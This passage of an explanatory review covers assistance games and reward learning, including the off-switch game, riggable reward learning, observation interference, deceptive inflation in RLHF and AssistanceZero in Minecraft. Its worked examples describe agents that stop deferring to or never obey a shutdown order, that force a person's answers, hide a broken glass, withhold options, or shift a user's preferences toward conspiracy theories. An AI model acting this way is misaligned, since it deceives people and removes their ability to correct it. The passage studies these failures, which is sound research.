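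Milli and colleagues use this kind of failure to detect missing features. Their method relies on a robot that acts on a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the reward function that makes the human's orders most probable, without any prior. After a single order, such a robot will follow it if any reward function in its model would make that order best. (The size of the estimated rewards needs a limit, since otherwise there is no single most probable one.)

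The robot begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each one, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others.

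Misjudging how reliable the human is also doesn't change which action looks best to a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the error scales all the estimated rewards by the same factor. The same error can change the choice of a robot that combines the human's orders with a prior, since the assumed reliability determines how much weight the orders get.

Carey shows that the test can miss other errors. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot still predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

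### Robots that expect people to teach them

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines a robot that has the correct candidate goals but still can't be corrected, because it misunderstands why people act as they do. A human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes. Once two blocks are stacked, the human places the third and the robot places the fourth. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.

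A literal robot assumes that the human chooses as if she were building alone. If she wanted the first shape, she would certainly put her block at the side. If she wanted the second, she could start with either position, so she would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is $b$, then seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$b' = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below 1/3, $b'$ is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the human instead starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the second shape. A human who wants the first shape can't get it whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

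Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *pragmatic* robot assumes that the human chooses her block partly to inform a literal robot. If she wanted the second shape, she would start on top, because only that shape has a block there and the literal robot would probably finish it correctly. A block at the side therefore suggests that she wants the first shape.

The pragmatic robot's probability for the first shape depends on how reliable it assumes the human to be. With $b = 0.2$, the literal robot's probability for that shape can't rise above 0.33. If the human imagines a literal robot that makes mistakes with $\beta = 1$, the formulas give the pragmatic robot a probability of 0.31 when it assumes $\beta = 1$ for the human, 0.71 for $\beta = 5$ and 0.95 for $\beta = 10$, so it builds the first shape only if it assumes that the human is fairly reliable.

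Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal when each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Computing the strategy then takes about as much work as solving the problem with a known goal. They checked the results by calculation for a range of initial beliefs and assumed levels of human reliability, using only the two block shapes and no human participants.

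They also suggest that pragmatic robots are more responsive to people "regardless of modeling accuracy". This is true in one sense in the block game, because once the pragmatic robot's assumed reliability is high enough, the human's block determines which shape they build, whether or not she is trying to teach. With the literal robot, her block makes no difference to the shape.

But a human who doesn't know this may choose the wrong signal. Suppose she wants the first shape with probability 0.2 and the second otherwise, and chooses her block as if she were building alone. The literal robot builds the wrong shape whenever she wants the first one, which is 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, because she starts at the side in half the cases where she wants the second shape. She could learn to start on top in those cases, but she can't do anything to make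 the literal robot build the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test users like her. They also excluded placements that fit neither goal, so their results don't cover a human who wants a third shape.

### Sure of the goal but not of the work

A robot can be certain of its reward function and still be unsure whether its next action will earn a good reward. Suppose the kitchen robot knows that its owner wants the old papers gone, but there is a 10% chance that it has picked up her tax records by mistake. Throwing out the right papers is worth +10, throwing out the records is worth -20, and keeping either is worth 0. Throwing out what it has picked up without asking is worth 7 on average. Letting her look first is worth 7.9, even if she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, so the robot waits.

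*The Veto Variable* uses this distinction to extend its conditions for deference beyond uncertainty about the goal. A human intervention has *corrective value* if it gives the agent information about its goal or prevents the agent from making a mistake. An agent that expects neither benefit, which the paper calls "settled", regards every intervention as interference.

The second kind of corrective value also fades, because a more competent agent makes fewer mistakes for people to catch. With these rewards, the robot stops showing the owner the papers once it picks up the wrong ones less than about 5% of the time. If it underestimates its error rate, it stops too early.

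The paper conjectures that settled agents are the normal case, because current training methods optimise behaviour against fixed rewards and don't represent the goal as hidden. An AI may understand that people gave it its goal and may have made a mistake, yet still be certain about what to pursue. That knowledge affects its choices only if its goal is defined as whatever those people intended. The paper also notes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's opposing view that training which rewards deference could make it stable, and says that no existing result resolves the question.

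### Keeping the agent uncertain for longer

Designers can try to prevent an agent from becoming wrongly confident by giving it a wider prior, and even a small probability on the truth can be enough. Suppose Carey's faulty robot thinks its reward function might have the wrong sign, and expects accidental shutdown orders 0.5% of the time. A shutdown order is then about 200 times more likely if the risky action is worth -50 than in any other case. The robot obeys the order if its prior gave at least a 0.6% probability to the sign being wrong.

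Designers can easily include uncertainty about a sign in the prior because they know what the alternative is, but it is harder to include a feature that nobody has thought of. Carey argues that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors. Even with a wider prior, the agent may still learn enough to stop deferring.

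Another remedy is to make the agent doubt its model of the human. But the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues implies that an agent that trusts her decisions less can also be less willing to wait for them. In the weekly example, doubting her decisions in general doesn't even delay when the robot stops waiting, because one approval and one veto still cancel out.

The robot defers for longer if it doubts her approvals more than her vetoes. Suppose she often approves without looking, so she approves removing half of the piles she wants to keep but vetoes removing only 1% of those she wants gone. A veto is then much stronger evidence than an approval. After one approval, a veto would still change the robot's mind, so it waits for her again. It stops waiting only after five approvals in a row. This is an improvement only if she really behaves this way. A robot that instead assumes she often vetoes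 by mistake has less reason to wait for her at all.

Finally, people's preferences can change. Milli and colleagues, like the basic assistance game, treat the human's preferences as fixed, so the agent's old evidence never goes out of date. Suppose instead that the owner has a 10% chance of reconsidering each week, and that when she does, she wants the papers gone with probability 0.8, whatever she wanted before. After her first approval, the robot acts alone for one week. By the third week, the probability that she wants the papers gone has fallen to 0.94, low enough for the robot to let her decide again. If she approves, it acts alone for two weeks before letting her decide again. If the weekly chance of reconsidering is 1% instead, the robot acts alone for 15 weeks after the first approval.

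An agent that expects preferences to change always has more to learn, so it keeps consulting the human. But if its designers overestimate how fast preferences change, it will wait unnecessarily. If the owner always wants the papers gone and errs one time in ten, each unnecessary wait loses 1 on average. Regular consultation also wouldn't help the robot with the three envelopes, because even if it asked her every week which one to save, it would treat each answer as a mistake.

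## What happens when the agent can influence what it is told?

In the examples so far, the robot could ask the owner a question, wait for her decision or ignore her, but it couldn't change what she said. Real agents often can. A robot could ask a leading question, pick a moment when she is distracted, or show her only part of what happened.

Suppose the robot has time for one task this evening, cooking or washing up. Again using invented numbers, cooking is worth 10 if the owner wants it, washing up is worth 4 if she wants that, and the wrong task is worth 0. The robot thinks the two wishes are equally likely. If it asks honestly and she answers truthfully, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it doesn't ask, it should cook, which is worth 5 on average.

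The robot can also force the answer "cook", for example by asking "Shall I cook?" while she is on the phone and nodding at everything. The value of doing so depends on how her answer enters the robot's reward:

- If the answer defines the reward, the robot's task is whatever she says it is. Forcing "cook" makes cooking worth 10 for certain, so the robot forces the answer.
- If her wish existed before the robot spoke and her answer is only evidence of it, a forced answer tells the robot nothing. Cooking is still worth 5, so the robot asks honestly.

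The owner gets 5 on average from a forced answer in both cases, but the robot whose reward depends on the answer counts this as 10.

An agent with a fixed reward of 10 for cooking has no reason to force her answer, because cooking earns the same reward whatever she says. But the problem would affect a fixed reward that depends on her words. The earlier one gave +10 for throwing out the papers if she had said she wanted them gone, so a robot that could make her say so would do it. The general formula behind that reward avoids this because it depends on the whole history, including how the robot got the answer. A designer who makes the reward depend only on the answer loses that protection.

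### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give formal definitions of this difference. They describe a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ after every complete history $h$. The agent then maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

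The agent's policy $\pi$ affects which history occurs, and therefore both the rewards and the probabilities that weight them.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and the agent merely finds out which one that is. Formally, there must be a distribution $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, which doesn't involve the agent's actions, such that

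$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A reward-learning process $\rho$ is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it learns on average. The mean reward function after history $h$ is $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$. The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e_\rho(h)$ is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

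This condition resembles a basic rule of probability, that an agent's expected future belief equals its present belief. A robot that gives "cook" a probability of 0.5 and asks honestly is equally likely to end up at 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it forces the answer "cook" and treats it as sincere, it will certainly end up at 1. Proper updating never does this, because an agent that knows what the evidence will show should already have changed its belief. Armstrong and colleagues show that the mean reward function of an unriggable process follows the same rule, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

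A robot can break the rule if it uses one model to predict the owner's answers and a conflicting one to interpret them. It has learned from experience, correctly, that she says "cook" whenever she is on the phone, yet it interprets her answers as if she always means what she says. A robot that used a single consistent model for both couldn't break the rule. If that model predicts the same answer whatever she wants, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief at 0.5.

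An agent that plays an assistance game and updates on a fixed $\theta$ by Bayes' rule therefore learns in an uninfluenceable way, at least according to its own model. The model can still be wrong. If the robot assumes that its owner nods while on the phone only when she wants cooking, it has no reason to seek out those moments, but her nods will mislead it.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

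Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between two careers. The reward function for becoming a banker gives 10 and the one for becoming a doctor gives 1, because success as a banker is easier. The child asks one parent and adopts that parent's answer as the correct reward function. The rule is the same in every row of this table, but the child's beliefs about the parents differ:

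| What the child believes | Learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The average is the same for both parents, but the child's choice matters when they disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

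The process in the middle row is influenceable because the correct career can't depend only on the environment. If it did, banker would have to be correct whenever the mother would say "banker", since hearing that from her makes the child certain. Doctor would likewise have to be correct whenever the father would say "doctor". If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", these requirements contradict each other.

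Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about the environment, and its later beliefs about the environment, averaged over what it might observe, equal its current ones.

The converse holds in a weaker sense. By Theorem 4 of the paper, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable substitute with the same mean reward function after every history, possibly with a larger set of environments, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. But the substitute may use strange reward functions. For instance, when the parents are independent and would both say banker, the paper's substitute has a "correct" reward of 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. We can therefore describe the agent as learning a fact about its environment, but it may not be a fact that anyone cares about.

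An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward for white winning, or as black, with a reward for black winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. This changes which reward goes with which side, but each reward function keeps a probability of one half, so the average belief stays the same and the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

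### Actions that are worse for every possible goal

An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The agent asks the mother because it would then score 10 - 1 = 9 under the banker reward, whereas asking the father would score 1 under the doctor reward. Yet asking the father is better under both reward functions, scoring 10 rather than 9 under the banker reward and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor reward.

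The robot can make the same mistake. If forcing the owner's answer lowers the reward by 1, forcing it and then cooking is worth 9 if she wants cooking and -1 if she doesn't. Cooking without asking is worth 10 or 0, which is better in both cases. But a robot whose reward depends on her answer still forces it, because it values forcing the answer at 9 and asking honestly at only 7.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following its best policy never makes this kind of sacrifice if its process is unriggable. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one. A relabelling changes which reward function each answer leads to, and keeps mixtures of reward functions in proportion. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of rewards and lead to a sacrifice with another.

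The researchers also trained agents by trial and error in a small grid. The father was one square from the starting point, and the mother was two squares away in the other direction. The agent could step one way to collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or the other way to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Every step cost 0.1. An agent that had asked nobody gave each career a probability of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with one whose reward depended on what she would say if asked.

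| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Reward by its own measure | Reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
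| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer changes its reward. In the second row, it avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor", and until it hears that, it can still count half the value of the money.

The theorem that information never hurts doesn't apply here, because the question also changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

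### What the person would have said

The comparison agent uses a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If someone wrote down the agent's reward function an hour ago and sealed it in the envelope, the agent can't change it. If someone will write it down in an hour, the agent can write its own first. The method defines the correct reward function as the one that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives it no information about what the person would have written.

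To apply this method, designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the correct reward function as the one that the learning process would have reached under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The result depends on the default. In the grid, the mother's answer counted as correct because the default was to walk to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have counted instead. The designers must also define "asking" and "parent", which the paper does not do.

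Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. This poses a problem for Russell's proposal that machines should get information about preferences from people while running. The two are compatible if what people say counts as evidence about an existing preference rather than as a change to the agent's goal.

### Hiding things for the human's benefit

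An agent that treats answers purely as evidence may still have reasons to alter what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. In the paper, an assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have given her more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

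If the assistant sees nothing that the human can't see, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and -2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, and they get 0. The assistant does best to turn logging on, which reveals its failures, because she then runs the experiment only after a success and they get 0.5 on average.

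This changes if the assistant has private information. Private information can also make the assistant bypass a rational human in the off-switch game. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of ten software versions. Only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software, and it can only remove versions from the list. Its best plan is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks will work.

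Each removal is interference if we look only at the action, because a shorter list contains less information. But if she knows why the assistant removes versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense, where the human knows the assistant's whole policy. The assistant also has no need to interfere if it can send her unlimited messages with no downside. Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

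The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processors, and the assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics processors. Her choice then shows which type she prefers, which helps the assistant choose for her later. This is interference even if she knows the assistant's policy. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if the two can talk freely, or if she uses her choice as a code for the preference it needs to learn. The example leaves out the trust she might lose in the assistant if she discovered the false label.

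Human mistakes can give the assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, a person must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. A noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ gets an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the summary, she always expects the better option to be worth 4 more, so she rarely chooses the wrong one. She makes more mistakes with the manual when it shows a difference of only 1.

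Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation assumes she understands it perfectly. The result also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because she now makes many mistakes even when the difference is 4, and knowing 7 is at stake helps her more. An assistant that misjudges her reliability could therefore hide information she would have used well. Still, the paper proves that for every value of $\beta$, there is some game where the assistant should interfere.

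In one simulation, a simulated, noisily rational human chose among five products. She could see one attribute of each product, while the assistant could see the other attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant it made the choice itself. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products lost useful information. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid, but having more private information gave it reason to hide more.

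Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. A user who doesn't know the list has been filtered could be misled. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about interference and let them turn it off.

### Feedback from someone who saw only part of it

In these games, the assistant takes account of how much the human can see, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback usually doesn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people compare pairs of behaviours after seeing only part of each, but the system that learns from their choices assumes they saw everything.

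Write $G(\xi)$ for the true total reward of a behaviour $\xi$, and $B(\xi' \mid o)$ for the probability that the person gives to behaviour $\xi'$ after seeing $o$. If each behaviour always produces the same observation $o(\xi)$, the system learns, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o(\xi))\, G(\xi')$$

This is how good the behaviour looks to the person, so an agent trained on it learns to look good.

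Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a glass. Leaving the pieces in view is worth -5, and hiding them is worth -6, because the owner may cut herself later. If she sees no pieces but notices that a glass is missing, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot broke it and hid the pieces, and an 80% chance that the glass is somewhere else, which is worth 0. She therefore rates the hidden breakage at 0.2 × -6 = -1.2, which is better than -5. Training on her feedback then favours hiding the pieces, even if the robot has no plan to mislead her. This changes only if she thinks the chance of a hidden breakage is at least 83%.

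Lang and colleagues define two ways a trained agent can go wrong, compared with the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the agent's performance more, and its learned score is higher. In *overjustification*, the agent reduces how much people underestimate it but earns less true reward. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

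They prove that the agent must do at least one of these things if its policy is best by the learned reward but not by the true reward, and the policy that is best by the true reward isn't best by the learned one. They assume that the same situation always looks the same to the person. In their examples, an agent installing software either hides error messages or produces long logs that the user doesn't want, depending on what she assumes when she sees no message.

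A system that knows exactly what the person believes can do better, but may still not learn the true reward. In the glass example, the owner's feedback depends only on the average value of two cases, a hidden breakage and a glass that is somewhere else. If we raise the value of the hidden breakage from -6 to -2 and lower the value of the glass being somewhere else from 0 to -1, the average is still 0.2 × -2 + 0.8 × -1 = -1.2. The system can't tell the two reward functions apart however much of this feedback it gets, but an agent that adopts the changed one will hide the pieces.

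More generally, two total-reward functions lead to the same feedback if their difference has the same average, under the person's beliefs, whatever she observes. In some problems, such functions can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect what the agent should do.

Lang and colleagues used four small cases with simulated feedback to test a system that was given the person's beliefs. It found the best policy in three cases, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one success to luck, because the feedback in that case wasn't enough to determine the reward.

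### Changing what the person wants

So far, the robot could influence what its owner saw or said, but not what she wanted. Now suppose she wants the washing-up done, and the robot fries onions until she is hungry enough to want dinner. She now says "cook" and means it. Cooking is worth 10 by her new wish but 0 by her earlier one, under which washing up would have been worth 4.

A fixed hidden parameter can't represent this change, because $\theta$ has one true value before the onions and another after. An agent that assumes a fixed $\theta$ will treat her answer as evidence that she wanted dinner all along. In the weekly example where the owner sometimes reconsidered, her wishes also changed, but the robot had no influence over the change.

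Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases with a *dynamic reward MDP*. At each step, the agent's action can change both the state and the person's reward parameter:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which counts as -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, it gets -100 + 100 + 100 = +100 after three steps, so it converts him. If it scores every step by his original preferences, it doesn't show him any conspiracy theories.

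Making $\theta$ part of the state lets the agent predict how Bob will change, but the designers still have to decide which of these scores it should maximise, and so whether the original Bob's judgement counts or the later Bob's. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until a coach persuades him to enjoy it, and many people would welcome that change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not show which influence is acceptable.

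They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

| Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | The agent may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
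| Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence works in one step |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to justify their choice |
| All of them, with none worse off than without the agent | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |

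Using the person's original preferences doesn't even ensure that the agent leaves them unchanged. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he would score every further step at -10.

Planning over a shorter period also has mixed effects. It would protect Bob, because the agent gains from converting him only from the third step onward. But clickbait brings a recommender system reward at once and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans over a short period uses clickbait that one planning further ahead may avoid.

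These toy examples assume that the agent already knows every reward function the person might have and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when there is nothing left to learn about her preferences. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

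Their own proposal, the last objective in the table, allows the agent to influence someone only if the agent's overall behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences that person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. They suggest that when no useful action passes, designers may need to consider whether to build the system at all.

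## Which working systems learn about the reward while they act?

Most of the agents described so far worked in tiny invented worlds. The best-known practical way to learn a reward from people is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. Almost all of the learning about the reward happens before anyone uses the chatbot.

### How a chatbot gets its reward function

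Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People then read two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict these picks. Developers usually assume that people choose according to the noisily rational formula, with the two replies as the options and $\beta = 1$, so if people pick one reply 73% of the time, its score ends up about 1 higher than the other's. The developers then freeze the reward model and train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, so the chatbot's reward is fixed from then on, like the kitchen robot's after its week of watching.

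The two phases can overlap. A 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward model with new comparisons while the agent trained (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). Even so, the agent only maximised the current scores and had no incentive to seek informative comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, has no separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly to fit people's choices.

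### What the finished chatbot can still infer

Although RLHF trains the chatbot on a fixed reward, the finished chatbot can still learn what a user wants. The reward model scores each reply in light of the conversation before it. If a user has said that her guests don't eat dairy, a recipe with butter should score badly. Training therefore favours a chatbot that uses the conversation to infer what the user wants, and the finished chatbot can do this without further changes to its network. The kitchen robot whose fixed reward depended on what the owner had said about the pile worked the same way.

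But basic RLHF gives the chatbot little reason to find out more. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, raters compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, and an ordinary one suits 80% of users. If a suitable recipe scores 10 and an unsuitable one 0, replying at once scores 8 on average. Asking about allergies first would score 9, after subtracting 1 for the delay. But the raters never see the better recipe that follows the question. If they give the question a 5, the chatbot learns to reply at once. A version of RLHF that Shani and colleagues published in 2024 addresses this problem by covering several turns.

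Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, cite evidence that language-model agents are often poor at inferring a user's intent during a conversation. The agents tend to make confident assumptions early on and then fail to recover from them. Ma, Qu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' failure to reliably track their uncertainty about what the user wants.

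### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant directly on an assistance game in a simulated version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A human player sees the plan of a house, while the assistant sees only the grid and the human's actions. There are about $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20.

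At each step, a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. Each correct placement or removal earns both players 1, and each wrong one loses them 1. (This follows the paper's description in words; its formula has the opposite sign.) If the assistant thinks a stone block belongs in some cell with probability $p$, placing it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. At $p = 0.4$, that is $-0.2$, so the assistant should leave the cell alone. If the human then lays a row of stone that points towards the cell and $p$ rises to 0.9, placing the block is worth 0.8.

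The researchers first tried PPO, a popular algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward. The shared reward also rose and fell with the human's actions, which made it harder for PPO to learn which of its own actions had helped.

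PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. They warn that rewarding only its own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so it could do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by simulating how the game could continue, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. An assistant can't do this directly, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a plan it can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that suggests actions, estimates the total reward still to come, predicts the human's next action, and gives probabilities for the block type in each cell of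 the plan.

Each simulation then runs as follows:

1. The search picks an assistant action, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations, those it has rarely tried, and those the network suggests.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't simulated before. The network estimates the reward from there on, and the search updates the values of the actions that led there.

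The average in the third step is

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history including the simulated human action. The assistant's belief about the plan therefore changes during the simulation, and the search can take account of what the assistant will have learned by each later step. The kitchen assistant that Fern and colleagues built could not do this.

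During training, the researchers know the plan of every house, so they can train the network's predictions against it. After training, the network no longer changes, and the assistant learns about a new house only through the network's memory of the game so far. In one comparison, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with this memory and effectively nothing without it.

The next table shows results on new houses with a simulated human:

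| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did just as well without the search, using only the network's suggested actions, so the extra computing time during play doesn't explain the assistant's lead over PPO.

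### Choosing a simulated human

The assistant trained with a simulated human, so the quality of the human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with real people, who completed 80% of a house in ten minutes when building alone.

Two of the models, including one that approximates the noisily rational human, only tried to maximise reward. They had almost finished by then, but they predicted real people's actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of people predicted actions much better, but the best predictor among them had completed only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to doing both well, as it had completed 75% and predicted actions almost as accurately. The recordings covered only 18 games played by five people.

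Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. This result suggests that a realistic assistant would need a human model based partly on data, whereas much of the theory of assistance games relies on the noisily rational model.

### Tests with real players

The researchers also trained two assistants the way companies train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan and acted only when it was confident, much like a code autocomplete tool. They made the second by fine-tuning the first one's network on recordings of an experienced player acting as the assistant. A simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

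The experiment didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. RLHF would have required people to judge single actions, and it's hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The results therefore don't show that training on an assistance game works better than RLHF.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5:

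| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on recordings | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

Although the reward counted only correct and incorrect blocks, the assistant learned useful behaviours that nobody had trained directly. After watching a player outline a foundation, it dug out the rest. It also inferred the shape of a roof from the player's actions and finished it while the player built another part of the house. Once, it made the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Participants were particularly impressed that it treated a single correction as evidence about the whole wall.

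The players and the assistant couldn't send each other messages, and there was no off switch, so the study can't show whether such an assistant would ask questions or accept being shut down. The players also had the plan in front of them and didn't have to work out what they wanted. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the chatbot had completed it. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the chatbot would have a reason to ask questions. For a coding assistant, the reward could come from tests hidden from the user, so the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed. The researchers haven't tried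 this yet, and its success would again depend on how closely the simulated user resembled a real one.

### How close to the best can an assistant get?

Laidlaw and colleagues don't prove how close AssistanceZero comes to the best possible assistant. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented work on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

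In this version of the assistance game, a human and an assistant play $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than in the basic assistance game, where it never does, but it still doesn't learn what reward its other responses would have produced.

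They measure performance by *assistance regret*:

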